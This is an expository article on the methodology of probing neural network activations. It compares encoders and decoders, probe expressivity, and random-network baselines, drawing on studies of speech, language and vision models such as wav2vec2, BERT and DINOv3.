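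The shared part can even be negative. For example, a unit might compute the difference between two features that each have a variance of 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Either feature alone explains 25% of the unit's variance, but together they explain all of it. Each feature's unique contribution is therefore 0.75, which leaves 1 − 0.75 − 0.75 = −0.50 for the shared part. Because it can be negative, the shared part is a remainder from subtraction and not an amount of variance in the layer.

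Conditional probing does a similar subtraction for decoders, but measures the result in bits of information about one feature rather than as a share of the activations.

### An encoder for speech and language models

Shen and colleagues applied this method to transformers and called it an "encoding probe". Besides BERT, they studied wav2vec2, a speech model with 12 layers of 768 units that was trained on 960 hours of audiobooks without labels. They compared this base version with one trained further on speech recognition and one they themselves trained to identify speakers.

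They described each moment of speech, or each token of text, with up to five sets of features:

| Feature set | Contents |
|---|---|
| Acoustics | 25 measurements of the sound, such as pitch and loudness |
| Phonetics | The probability of each phone (speech sound) at that moment |
| Speaker | A label for the person speaking |
| Syntax | Part of speech, grammatical relation, depth in the syntax tree, depth of the whole tree, position in the sentence, sentence length |
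| Lexicon | 100 numbers from fastText for the form and meaning of the word |

The encoder was a ridge regression on about 230,000 moments of speech. Shen and colleagues chose the penalty from nine values by cross-validation, testing each value on held-out parts of the training data. They fitted one encoder with all the features, then removed one set of features, chose the penalty again and refitted. The rise in unexplained variance is the unique contribution of the removed set. Kriegeskorte and Douglas recommend comparing whole models in this way instead of an encoder's weights, because a feature's weight depends on which other features are in the model.

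For comparison, they trained linear decoders on the base version of wav2vec2. At the best layer for each task, the decoders identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the phone with 70.3%, with every speaker and every phone weighted equally. These scores are not comparable because the two tasks differ in difficulty and number of labels, so the higher score for speakers does not show that the network mainly represents voices.

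The encoder gave the opposite ranking. Removing the speaker labels raised the unexplained variance less than removing either acoustics or phonetics. Removing acoustics had a larger effect than removing speaker labels at every layer, including layer 12, where the speaker decoder had reached 94.5%.

Speaker identity could also make a small unique contribution because the other features already predict it. Shen and colleagues tested this by predicting the speaker from acoustics and phonetics together. A linear classifier was right only 7.1% of the time, compared with about 0.4% for always naming the most common speaker. So acoustics and phonetics cannot account for much of the speaker's contribution, at least in a form that a linear encoder could use.

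Further training changed the contributions as one would expect. In the version trained for speech recognition, the speaker contributed less than in the base version, and in the upper layers phonetics contributed more and acoustics less. In the version trained to identify speakers, removing acoustics or phonetics made almost no difference from about layer 7 upwards. Without the speaker labels, the encoder could explain almost nothing in those layers, whereas the full encoder explained most of the variance in layers 9 to 12. A decoder could identify phones from the top layers of this network far better than chance, even though phones made up a negligible part of the activity.

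The result for speakers may not extend to new voices. Shen and colleagues trained the network on the same 100 hours of recordings that they later used for the encoder, so it had already learned to tell these speakers apart. A version of wav2vec2 that other researchers had trained to identify speakers in different recordings gave results much like the base version's. Shen and colleagues say this may be because that training used different recordings or a different procedure.

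### Does syntax add anything to words?

The second test addressed the worry behind control tasks, that a decoder may recover a word's part of speech only by identifying the word. Shen and colleagues removed syntax from the encoder but kept the fastText vectors, and the unexplained variance rose in BERT and in both versions of wav2vec2, the base model and the one trained for speech recognition. They conclude that correlation with words cannot explain all the syntactic information that decoders recover. Removing the lexicon raised the unexplained variance more than removing syntax did in all three networks, and both effects were larger in BERT than in the speech models.

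The experiment does not establish that the network represents grammar beyond word identity, because fastText vectors only partly capture word identity when the mapping is linear. A linear classifier predicted part of speech from these vectors with only 62.8% accuracy, whereas a lookup table of English words reached 86% on a comparable task in experiments by Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues. Part-of-speech labels might therefore help the encoder by supplying information about the word itself that it could not extract from fastText.

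The syntax set also contains the word's position and the length of the sentence, which the vectors barely predict (R² of about 0.01 for each). BERT receives every token's position as input, so a contribution from position would be unsurprising and would have little to do with grammar. Removing the six features separately from an encoder that includes a label for every distinct word would give a clearer answer.

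Other checks make it unlikely that the contributions are artifacts of the method. Shen and colleagues got almost identical results when they shuffled a feature set among the examples, which keeps the number of inputs the same, instead of removing it. The results also barely changed across ten repetitions with other random samples. The greater contribution of words and syntax after training in speech recognition also appeared in larger versions of wav2vec2 and in HuBERT, another speech model.

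### Different features, same predictions

Critics of encoders have questioned whether a high R² is evidence for the particular features in the model. Suppose a unit's activation is 2a + 4b, where a is a word's number and b its grammatical role, each coded as −1 or 1. A researcher who instead used the features (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 could predict the same activation with weights of 3√2 and −√2. The two encoders make identical predictions, so they have the same R² on any data. Treating that R² as evidence for number and role in particular would be an example of what the neuroscientist Jörn Diedrichsen has called the feature fallacy.

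The ridge penalty does not distinguish between the two sets in this example, because the squared weights add up to 20 in both cases. Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain that a penalty rules out some alternatives. If the researcher had left out the division by √2, the weights would be 3 and −1, their squares would add up to 10, and ridge regression would distinguish between the two sets. But infinitely many sets would still make the same predictions as the original.

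So even an encoder with a perfect score would not provide a complete list of the features in a region. It would identify only the space of activity patterns that the features can produce together. This problem has less effect on the contributions that Shen and colleagues report, because those are for whole sets of features. Replacing six syntactic features with six mixtures of the same features would leave the contribution of syntax unchanged, apart from small effects of the penalty. Mixing syntactic features with lexical ones would change it, but the resulting sets would no longer correspond to "syntax" and "words".

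An encoder can also succeed when its features differ from the network's own in more than their arrangement. In one simulation, the features were the five decimal digits of each number from 0 to 99,999, and the activations were the 17 digits of its binary form. A linear encoder fitted to 90% of the numbers predicted the binary patterns for the rest. On average, its prediction for a number was closer to the correct pattern than to 70% of the patterns in the test set, where chance would be 50%. Binary numbers are not made of decimal digits, but the encoder succeeds because the two systems are related. A large number has both a large first decimal digit and a 1 at the start of its binary form.

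Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe the general mistake as treating a single model's significant success as evidence that the model is right. They recommend comparing several models and reporting how much of the explainable variance each one accounts for. In the number example, decimal digits explain about two thirds of the variance in the first binary digit but only 3% in the last, so an R² for the whole pattern would show that something was missing. An encoder given the binary digits would explain all the variance, but the comparison only helps if someone thinks of trying them.

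### Large feature sets and missing ones

Comparing models is also difficult because the larger feature set has an advantage. Ivanova and colleagues give the extreme example of a set that lists every letter of every word in a sentence. It would almost certainly predict a language model's activations better than a set of syntactic labels, but it would offer little insight into how the network represents the sentence. Testing on new examples does not solve this, since the letters carry more information. The problem gets worse with a very expressive encoder, which could compute the labels from the letters. If one feature set completely determines another, an encoder with unlimited expressivity can never do worse with the first than with the second.

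Shen and colleagues tested how much the size of a feature set affected their comparison. When they compressed the lexicon's 100 numbers to the 25 combinations that vary most, matching the size of the acoustic set, the lexicon's contribution to wav2vec2 fell to 57% of its original value. With 10 combinations, it fell to 29%. They therefore regard rankings of different feature sets within a network as tentative and put more trust in comparisons of the same set across networks. By that standard, the finding that speech recognition training reduces the speaker's contribution is firmer than the finding that speakers contribute less than acoustics. Compression is an imperfect correction for size because it also discards real information about words.

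Features that nobody listed are harder to deal with. An encoder can assign variance only to the features it receives, so a missing feature that correlates with a listed one inflates the listed one's contribution. In the example with an R² of 0.60, the 5 points unique to syntax might vanish if the researcher added each word's position. Decoders have the same weakness, but an encoder's unexplained variance, 40% in this example, shows how much the list leaves out, though not which listed features' contributions are inflated.

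The choice of stimuli can make it easier to test new candidates. Naselaris and colleagues point out that an experiment with only faces and houses can hardly test any description except "face or house". They recommend natural scenes, to which researchers can later apply feature sets they had not thought of when they collected the data. Ordinary text serves the same purpose for a language model, and researchers can easily save activations for new sentences.

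### Variance and importance

Even a complete and fair division of the variance among features might not show which ones matter to the network. In the layer where number switches unit A between −5 and 5 and tense switches unit B between −1 and 1, number accounts for 96% of the variance. But if the next layer gives unit B a weight five times as large as unit A's, number and tense affect its result equally.

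Trained networks do develop differences of this size. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to output two independent features of its input: an easy one, which a weighted sum of the inputs could compute, and a highly nonlinear one. The network output both features perfectly on new inputs. It computed both outputs linearly from its last hidden layer, but in that layer the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. Most units responded to the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard one generally varied more with the easy one.

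Part of the reason is that networks tend to learn easy features first, and the features they learn first take up more of the variance. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Another reason is that a nonlinear feature can be computed in several ways that leave different patterns in the activations, so its variance is spread over more dimensions. How much variance a feature takes up also depends on how common it is in the training data. The same kinds of bias appear in transformers and image-recognition networks.

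This limits what Shen and colleagues' encoder can show. Phones account for almost no variance in the top layers of the speaker-identification network, but that alone does not prove that the network ignores them. Shen and colleagues describe their method as observational and do not claim that it shows what the network uses in its computations.

The objection also applies to the brain studies that encoders come from. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann first reported the experiment in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), where they speculate that brains may have the same bias. If so, a model could explain most of the variance in a brain region's activity by capturing only its simplest features, and miss the more complex signals that interest researchers most.

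Ignoring variance would not help. Only two dimensions of the small network's last hidden layer can affect its two outputs, so a measure that gave every dimension equal weight would mostly describe activity that has no effect on the answers. Lampinen and colleagues also note that variance affects how much the activations must change to alter the output, and that biased representations can influence what a network learns later. They recommend starting from a full account of the network's behaviour, because a researcher who knows that the network outputs the hard feature will notice if the analysis of its activations has failed to find it.

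## The case for letting the research question decide

Almost any decoder can read grammatical number from a layer even when number accounts for very little of the layer's activity. Researchers who prefer powerful decoders, linear decoders or encoders would score such a layer quite differently, and all their scores could be correct. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky conclude that no single design suits every purpose. A researcher should first state the question a study is supposed to answer, then choose a mapping direction and expressivity that can answer it. Ivanova and her colleagues criticize *Pareto Probing* for looking for a preferred class of probes without accounting for how constraints vary with the goal.

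They describe five goals, drawn partly from research on the brain, and recommend a design for each:

| Goal | Question about grammatical number | Mapping direction | Expressivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing whether a feature is predictable | Do the activations hold any information about number? | Decoder | Unlimited |
| Comparing feature sets | Does the layer vary more with grammatical number or with how many things a noun refers to? | Encoder | May be unlimited if the feature sets are comparable |
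| Guiding interventions | Which activations should a researcher change to find out whether the network uses number? | Either | No theoretical limit |
| Determining whether a feature is usable | Could the next layer extract number easily? | Decoder | Limited to what the next layer could compute, or measured |
| Discovering emergent structure | Do all nouns change in the same way from singular to plural? | Either | Set by the hypothesis, and preferably simple |

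### Five claims about grammatical number

After "The keys to the cabinet", a language model should predict "are" rather than "is", because the verb agrees with "keys", not "cabinet". A researcher could ask all five questions about one of the model's middle layers. The scores below are invented to show what the researcher could claim from a good result.

To test predictability, the researcher trains decoders of many sizes on the activations for nouns and keeps the one that does best on validation data. If it labels 99% of new nouns correctly, the layer holds information about grammatical number. Ivanova and colleagues put no limit on this decoder because the question is only whether some mapping exists, and a limited decoder might miss it. An equally powerful decoder should do about as well on any other layer, so testing predictability makes more sense for features whose presence is in doubt.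 One of their examples is work that tries to decode the sizes of objects from networks trained only on text.

The second question compares two properties of the same nouns: grammatical number and the quantity of things they refer to. These usually match, but "scissors" is plural even for one pair, and "team" is singular for many people. Because of this overlap, decoders might recover both properties with over 90% accuracy. If an encoder for grammatical number had an R² of 0.04 and one for quantity had an R² of 0.01, the researcher could claim that the layer varies more with grammar than with quantity. Ivanova and colleagues prefer encoders here because, when two feature sets are equally decodable, the one that explains more variance is probably closer to the network's own representation. They would also call a speech system closer to a phonetic processor than to a syntactic one if phonetic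 features predicted its activity better than syntactic features did. That conclusion is risky when both scores are low. In the noun example, grammatical number would leave 96% of the layer's variance unexplained.

Neither result shows whether the model uses number to choose the verb. To find out, the researcher has to change the activations, and a probe can help decide which ones. An encoder can pick out single units that respond strongly to number, which the researcher can then switch off. If the information is spread across the layer, a decoder can find the pattern that goes with number, and the researcher can erase it or change it from singular to plural. The researcher then judges the result by the model's behaviour rather than the probe's score. If the model chooses the right verb 95% of the time normally, 60% after the researcher erases the pattern, and 94% after the researcher erases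 a random part of the activations of the same size, the pattern must have influenced the choice.

This would not show that the model works out number in this layer. Ivanova and colleagues point out that removing part-of-speech information from an early layer would harm a network's performance even if the network processed parts of speech several layers later. They see no theoretical reason to limit the probe's expressivity. In a footnote, they mention the suspicion that simpler probes are better at finding features with a causal role, though nobody had shown this systematically. Either way, a probe only identifies candidates. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), the activation components that a linear probe weighted most overlapped only weakly with those that most affected the model's answers.

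For the fourth question, the decoder should imitate whatever reads the layer next. The model predicts the verb from the activations at "cabinet", the last word before it. If a linear decoder can recover the subject's grammatical number (plural, for "keys") from those activations in 96% of new sentences, a unit in the next layer could compute it with one weighted sum. Ivanova and colleagues warn that this is only one idea of what makes information usable. Many neurons compute nonlinearly in their dendrites, the branches that receive signals, so a brain area may be able to use much more information than a linear decoder finds. They ask researchers to give precise reasons for any limit on the decoder, or to measure how hard the decoding is. For an artificial network, He and colleagues suggest a decoder that copies the circuit carrying information from one component to the next.

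To look for structure, the researcher turns a guess about the layer into the form of the mapping. One guess is that the plural adds the same vector, v, to the activations of every noun:

activations("keys") ≈ activations("key") + v

The researcher averages the difference between plural and singular over 500 nouns to get v, then adds v to the singulars of 100 other nouns to predict their plurals. If v accounts for 70% of the squared change in the new nouns, the layer represents the plural largely as a constant shift. Adding v is a very simple encoder. A multilayer encoder might account for 90%, but that would not test the guess that the shift is constant. According to Ivanova and colleagues, simple structure of this kind can help identify a network's biases, give people a rough intuition for how it behaves, and lead to general principles about trained networks.

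### A debate about linear mappings

The paper on artificial networks grew out of an argument among neuroscientists. In October 2020 the conference on Cognitive Computational Neuroscience (CCN) held its first "generative adversarial collaborations" (GACs), in which researchers with opposing views try to establish where they disagree and what evidence could settle it. CCN's *2020 GACs* (2020) gives the programme of a three-hour workshop on linear and nonlinear mappings between brain activity and features. Leyla Isik spoke for "Team Linear" on vision and Kohitij Kar for "Team Nonlinear", and other speakers argued the same two sides for language. According to the organisers, linear models are popular because they work with little data and because many researchers consider them easier to interpret and a plausible imitation of readout in the brain.

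All six organisers, including Isik, then wrote the 2022 position paper *Beyond linear regression*. It deals with expressivity, and most of its arguments apply equally to encoders and decoders. Researchers usually justify linear mappings by appealing to predictive accuracy, interpretability or biological plausibility. The organisers found that each of these covers two or three separate goals, and that few of the goals require a linear mapping.

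Some researchers who want predictive accuracy only need to predict a feature better than chance, for instance to show that the primary visual cortex holds information about a scene that a person is only imagining. They can use any mapping that succeeds on new data. Others want an encoder accurate enough to stand in for the brain, so that they can run thousands of experiments on a computer and repeat the most promising ones with people. They could use any features, even raw pixels, if the predictions came close to the limit set by noise. Linearity has a theoretical advantage only for the remaining goal, comparing feature sets.

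In the strict sense, a mapping is interpretable if a person can read each weight as the contribution of one named feature, such as "faces". This requires a linear mapping, preferably one with most weights at zero. It also restricts researchers to features that already have names, which may not fully describe what neurons respond to. For example, neurons that neuroscientists call face-responsive can respond more strongly to certain images generated by a network than to natural images of faces. In a looser sense, researchers test whether two systems, such as a visual area and an image-recognition network, represent things alike up to some transformation. The transformation is often linear, but it only has to match a well-specified hypothesis. In the loosest sense, researchers need only describe the feature set as a whole, for example as "phonological features", and they can use any mapping.

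A biologically plausible mapping can imitate how the brain reads out information, which a linear decoder roughly approximates, or model how a scanner measures activity. Blood flow responds to neural activity with a delay, and the shape of this response varies across the brain. A flexible linear model needs many parameters to capture the shape, while a nonlinear formula based on physiology needs relatively few, so the nonlinear mapping is both simpler and more realistic here. Researchers record the activations of artificial networks directly, so probes for these networks don't need to model the measurement process.

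Even when theory sets no limit on a probe's expressivity, a more expressive probe may predict worse. *Retrieval-Based Brain Decoding by Alignment, not Complexity* (2026) reports that linear mappings consistently outperformed shallow nonlinear ones, even though the aim was prediction. Its explanation is that brain scans blur the nonlinear detail and that the pretrained networks supplying the features have already done most of the nonlinear processing. *Mind the Gap* (2025) predicted in the opposite direction, from language models to brain responses, and its full title states that a nonlinear approach is required. As a control, it included a multilayer encoder without nonlinear steps, which separates the benefit of nonlinearity from that of compressing the features into fewer dimensions. "Unlimited" in the table is therefore best read as permission to try expressive probes and to choose between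 probes by how well they predict held-out data.

### When an expressive probe hides the difference

The two papers give different advice on how expressive a mapping should be when comparing feature sets. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky allow an encoder of unlimited expressivity, with some caveats. *Beyond linear regression* warns that a powerful nonlinear mapping could erase the differences the researcher wants to measure. Its example is a study of whether an early or a late layer of an image-recognition network better predicts activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area. An expressive mapping could compute the late layer's features from the early layer's, and the two layers would then predict that activity equally well.

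The effect is easy to reproduce with a single unit whose activation is 1 for plural nouns and 0 for singular ones. Suppose one feature set is the number label, and the other is two yes-or-no properties that match for singular nouns and differ for plural ones, with all four combinations equally common. A linear encoder has an R² of 1 with the label and 0 with the two properties, while an unlimited encoder has an R² of 1 with either set.

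The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky make an exception for feature sets that determine one another. They write that an unlimited encoder provides no insight whatsoever in such cases. Both examples fall under this exception, since the early layer determines the late one and the two properties determine number. But the exception covers far more cases, because a network computes its activations from the text, so any feature set detailed enough to identify each sentence also determines every activation. In principle, an unlimited encoder would reach an R² of 1 with all such sets, so it can only compare coarse ones, such as grammatical labels that many sentences share. Researchers can still compare detailed sets if they also score the complexity of the mapping, as *Beyond linear regression* proposes. In the number example, the number label would score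 better because it needs only one weight, while the two properties need a hidden layer.

Restricting the mapping to be linear may not be enough to preserve the differences between networks. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this with 20 vision networks and millions of human judgments about which of three pictures was the odd one out. They fitted a linear transformation to each network's activations so that the similarities between pictures predicted people's choices. Then they used one of the fitted networks to generate artificial choices, with about as much randomness as people's, and refitted all 20 networks to these. If linear mappings preserve the differences between networks, the network that generated the choices should predict them best.

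The comparison identified the right network less than half the time with 100,000 artificial choices, and still less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million, where chance is 5%. Stricter transformations made the right network easier to identify but lowered the accuracy of the predictions. Avitan and Golan caution that their results are for behaviour and do not show how severe the problem is for brain recordings. Schaeffer et al. (2024), in *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About the Brain?*, raise a similar concern about brain recordings, arguing that high scores may reflect the biases of linear regression more than any likeness to the brain.

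Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) argue in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* that researchers can identify the right model without giving up accurate prediction. In their view, the right class of mappings is the strictest one that predicts an individual's activity as accurately as possible from that of another individual of the same kind.

In one test, the individuals were copies of an image-recognition network that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Linear mappings between copies were only moderately accurate in the intermediate layers, because every unit passes its weighted sum through a nonlinear function. Thobani and colleagues got much better predictions by undoing this function, applying a linear mapping, and then reapplying the function. A seven-layer probe predicted hardly any better than this method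 and was worse at telling the network's layers apart. Matching individual units between copies is much stricter than linear regression, and it did worse on both measures.

With human brain scans, however, ordinary ridge regression did best. The appropriate expressivity therefore depended on the system and the measurements, even though the research question stayed the same. Researchers can't learn this from a list of goals, but for an artificial network they can learn it by training several copies.

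The same experiments complicate the recommended mapping direction. When Thobani and colleagues compared models of the human visual system, linear mappings from the models to the brain barely distinguished them, while mappings from the brain to the models distinguished them clearly. An encoder can give irrelevant features a weight of zero, so features that the brain lacks barely lower a model's score. The reverse mapping exposes those features because it has to predict them from brain activity. For large feature sets, an encoder alone could therefore miss an important difference.

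### What the choice of goal leaves open

Separating the goals explains why researchers with different preferences often talk past each other. Pimentel and colleagues want to know how much information the activations hold, while Naselaris and colleagues want to know which features a brain region mainly represents. A high score on one question doesn't contradict a low score on the other. Drawing on the experience of 15 teams, Blohm, Peters and colleagues (2024) report in *Generative Adversarial Collaborations* that some teams found their controversy had largely disappeared once they agreed on vocabulary, though such disputes seem to be the rarer kind. Real disagreements remain in probing too. Two researchers who both want to know whether number is usable can still disagree about what the next layer can compute.

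The recommendations also lack a direct test. In a short workshop paper without experiments, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky argue from general principles and from the practice of neuroscientists. Avitan and Golan's method suggests a test. Researchers could build networks in which they control how number is stored and used, probe them with the recommended designs and with others, and count how often each design leads to the right conclusion.

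Many studies also have more than one goal. Lasri and colleagues measured how much information BERT holds about grammatical number and then used their decoders to intervene on the model. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) distinguishes extrinsic probing, which asks whether a property is predictable, from intrinsic probing, which also asks how the network encodes it. An intrinsic study needs an expressive decoder to test whether the property is predictable and a restricted one to examine how it is encoded.

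Researchers can usually solve this problem by fitting several probes, which takes little compute. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which reconstructs a network's input from its activations, starts with a linear decoder and adds increasingly large multilayer parts. It also repeats the fitting with shuffled targets as a control. Readers can use the linear result to assess usability and the largest decoder's result to assess predictability.

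Another difficulty with having several probes is that researchers can choose their goal after seeing the results. Suppose a linear decoder labels 70% of nouns correctly, a multilayer decoder labels 95%, and an encoder has an R² of 0.01. The researchers can present this as a successful test of predictability. If the linear decoder had reached 95%, they could have presented the study as a test of usability, and if the R² had been high, as a test of what the layer mainly represents. With five independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky urge researchers to state their goals explicitly, but researchers who first state a goal in the finished paper could still have chosen it to fit the results. They could prevent this by recording the goal and design before fitting any probes, or reduce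 the problem by reporting every probe they tried.

He et al., with Ivanova as a senior author, later extended parts of the approach from probes to interpretability methods in general. They ask researchers to state which of three levels their claims belong to in the neuroscientist David Marr's scheme. For grammatical number, a claim may be about what the model can do (complete sentences grammatically), the steps it takes (find the subject, identify its number, choose the matching verb), or its parts (a certain set of neurons encodes the subject's number). They also recommend using encoders to find gaps in what researchers know about a layer's activity.

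Shen and colleagues cite the earlier work on mapping direction and, like Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, treat encoders and decoders as answering complementary questions. They argue for encoders but consider a decoder indispensable for finding out whether a speech model stores speakers' identities, which matters for privacy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise separates two of the goals. It presents a linear probe as a test of whether a property is linearly accessible and warns that probing alone cannot show whether the model depends on that property. Researchers agree less about expressivity. A probe's accuracy depends on its own capacity as well as on the activations, and in October 2026 *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* still described the field as divided over what to do about this.

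## Does accurate linear decoding show how a network organises its activations?

When a linear decoder recovers grammatical number from a network's activations, many researchers conclude that number is one of the main axes along which the network arranges nouns. Others object that almost any property can be linearly decoded from a layer with enough varied units, whether or not training has organised the activations around that property.

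The first view draws on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as vectors in activation space. Lee and colleagues found two new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They distinguish a strong version, which covers every feature a network uses, from a weak one, which covers only some. The strong version has known counterexamples, and the weak one is too loose to refute easily. Much of the work they surveyed assumes the hypothesis to justify linear tools rather than testing it. Neither version specifies how much of a layer's activity a feature accounts for.

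### Why random activations can be enough

The objection rests on a theory of random features from 2007, which Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, apply to probes. The four activation pairs that no linear decoder could separate show how it works. Suppose the next layer has three untrained units, which receive the two activations a and b:

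| Pair (a, b) | Number | max(0, 2a − b) | max(0, 2b − a) | max(0, a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | singular | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | singular | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | plural | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | plural | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A linear decoder with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and −1 gives 0 for both singular pairs and 1 for both plural ones, although none of these units has learned anything about grammar. With a few dozen random units instead of three, some set of weights will almost always separate the two groups.

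The general argument has four steps:

1. Each random unit computes some simple function of the input. Imagine an endless supply of such units.
2. If a feature depends smoothly enough on the input, it equals an average over the whole supply, with a suitable weight for each unit.
3. A real layer is a random sample of d units from the supply. As in an opinion poll, the average over the sample approximates the full average, and a larger sample gives a smaller error.
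4. The average over the sample is a weighted sum of activations, which is what a linear decoder computes.

Kutluozen and colleagues show that the expected squared error for k features is at most kK²R²/d, where d is the number of units in the layer, K limits the size of each unit's response, and R (unrelated to the R² of a probe) measures how complicated the features are. For one feature with K = 1 and R = 5, a layer of 1,000 units has an expected error of at most 0.025. If the feature's variance is 1, this means an R² of at least 0.975. With R = 50, the limit is 2.5, which is larger than the variance and so doesn't guarantee any decoding accuracy.

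Testing on new inputs does not expose the problem, because the weighted sum works for them too. But the theorem only establishes that good weights exist, not whether a researcher could find them with a limited number of examples or how many units a realistic feature needs.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

Researchers can check how much of a decoder's accuracy depends on the network's training by fitting the same decoder to a copy of the network with random weights. Hewitt and Manning did this for syntax trees, and Voita and Titov for parts of speech. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) found that linear decoders did about as well on an untrained network as on the trained one. The network builds molecules step by step, and the decoders recovered several chemical properties from its activations for 32,054 molecules. They scored 0.586 for drug-likeness on the trained network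 and 0.581 on the untrained one. For every other property, the two scores were within 0.036 of each other, and the untrained network was slightly ahead for molecular size and weight. Only the trained network could produce good molecules that chemists could synthesise, so training had clearly changed the network in ways that these decoders do not detect.

Because a single untrained copy might do unusually well or badly by chance, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares a trained network with 100 random copies. In one test, on spatial information, the decoder still had an R² of about 0.38 after the input embeddings had passed through randomised layers. The fully trained network did about 25 standard deviations better in its final layers.

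A linear decoder can also succeed on an untrained network simply because the activations carry information about position. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) tested whether a language model's activations reveal which of an agent's calls to software tools depend on one another. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a linear decoder scored 0.869 on the trained model and 0.755 on a randomly initialised one. A decoder given only the positions of the calls scored 0.792, and adding the random model's activations lowered this by 0.053. The random model's activations contained some information about position but nothing else useful. A two-layer probe on the trained model scored 0.866, no better than the linear one.

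### The share of activity that features explain

Beating an untrained network shows that training made a feature easier to decode, but the feature could still be a minor part of the activations. Kutluozen and colleagues define the strongest claim that a researcher might want to make. A network has a linear world model of a list of features if

activations = W · features + constant + remainder

where the remainder is uncorrelated with the features and its variance is at most σ² times the variance that the features contribute. If σ² is 0.1, the features account for at least 91% of the layer's variance. The network itself may be highly nonlinear, since the definition only concerns how its activations relate to the features.

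Kutluozen and colleagues propose three tests for such a model. Reverse predictivity is the R² of a linear encoder that receives all the features on the list:

reverse R² = V(features) / (V(features) + V(remainder))

Here V is the variance each part contributes, summed over all units. If two features each have their own unit in a layer of 1,000 independent units with equal variance, the reverse R² is 0.002, however accurately a decoder recovers the features.

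A low value could also mean that the list is short and the layer has many dimensions. With r independent features, a linear encoder's predictions can vary along at most r dimensions, so it does best if these are the r dimensions in which the activations vary most. Statisticians call these the leading principal components. The ceiling on reverse R² is their share of the total variance:

ceiling = (λ₁ + … + λᵣ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

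where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th component and d is the number of units. If the variances are 5, 3, 1 and 1, the ceiling for two features is 0.8, and a reverse R² of 0.4 is half of what any two features could reach.

The second test, spectral concentration, measures how closely the features line up with the leading components, regardless of how much variance each component has. The researcher keeps the first r components, rescales each to a variance of 1 and fits the encoder again. In the example, features that explained all of the second component and nothing else would have a reverse R² of 0.3 and a spectral concentration of 0.5.

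In the third test, researchers fit a decoder under one condition and apply it under another, such as a different drawing style. A network that fails the tests does not have a linear world model of the listed features, but passing them does not prove that it has one.

### A simulation with known features

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the tests on small networks for which they knew the answer. They made each input by scrambling two numbers between −1 and 1 with a fixed set of 256 random cosine functions. Each network had one hidden layer. They left some networks with random weights and trained the others so that a linear readout could recover the two original numbers. Half of the trained networks had weight decay, a penalty on large weights. A readout needs large weights to recover a feature from dimensions with little variance, so they expected the penalty to push the features into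 the dimensions with the most variance.

With about 100 units or more, linear decoding was practically perfect even for random networks. At 1,024 units, the results were:

| Network | Decoding R² | Reverse R² | Ceiling | Spectral concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.78 | 0.80 | close to 1 |
| Random | about 1 | about 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.71 |

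When plotted in activation space, the square of possible inputs formed a flat sheet in the network trained with weight decay and a saddle in the random network. Both networks are nonlinear, but only the trained one had removed the resulting curvature. The gap between 0.99 and 0.78 also shows that two networks can learn the same task perfectly and still differ in how much of their activity it accounts for.

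Dividing a score by its ceiling can also hide a real difference, as the table shows. The random network's ratio looks respectable, at about four fifths, because its two leading components follow the features fairly closely, but those components hold only a quarter of the variance. Kutluozen and colleagues recommend reporting both the ratio and the raw score.

### A trained vision network

To test large networks, they generated cartoon scenes with four people and two animals, each with a horizontal position and a depth. They drew 10,000 scenes in each of two styles, one set under water and the other in the Wild West. They probed DINOv3, a vision network trained without labels, for these 12 values, using 768 activations per picture. The control was the same network with random weights.

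| Measure | Trained | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding R², same ridge penalty for both | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Decoding R², penalty chosen by cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Reverse R² as a share of the ceiling (underwater scenes) | 35% | 5% |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation of decoded and true positions, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation of decoded and true positions, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

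(The correlations come from activations averaged over all parts of the picture, the other figures from a single summary position in the network.)

DINOv3 is therefore far from a linear world model of these positions, even though a decoder recovers them well. Training did bring the positions much closer to the leading components. The first 17 components contain 90% of the variance that the positions can predict, compared with the first 55 to 59 in random copies.

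The first two rows differ because a ridge penalty shrinks the probe's weights more when activations are small, and the random networks' activations had 14 to 29 times less variance than the trained ones. For a single activation and a penalty of 1, the weight keeps 91% of its unpenalised value if the activation's sum of squares is 10, but only 33% if that sum is 20 times smaller. The probe's settings therefore caused half of the random network's apparent failure.

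Some features were easier to decode than others from a network with random weights. In an earlier set of pictures, each showing one cartoon face, the random network matched DINOv3 for the position and size of the face and for skin colour, with an R² above 0.85. For the eyes and mouth, its R² was at most 0.23, compared with 0.67 to 0.99 for DINOv3. Accurate decoding is therefore better evidence of learning when the feature is a small detail than when it changes most of the picture. With two faces per picture, however, even DINOv3 had an R² below about 0.45 for every feature.

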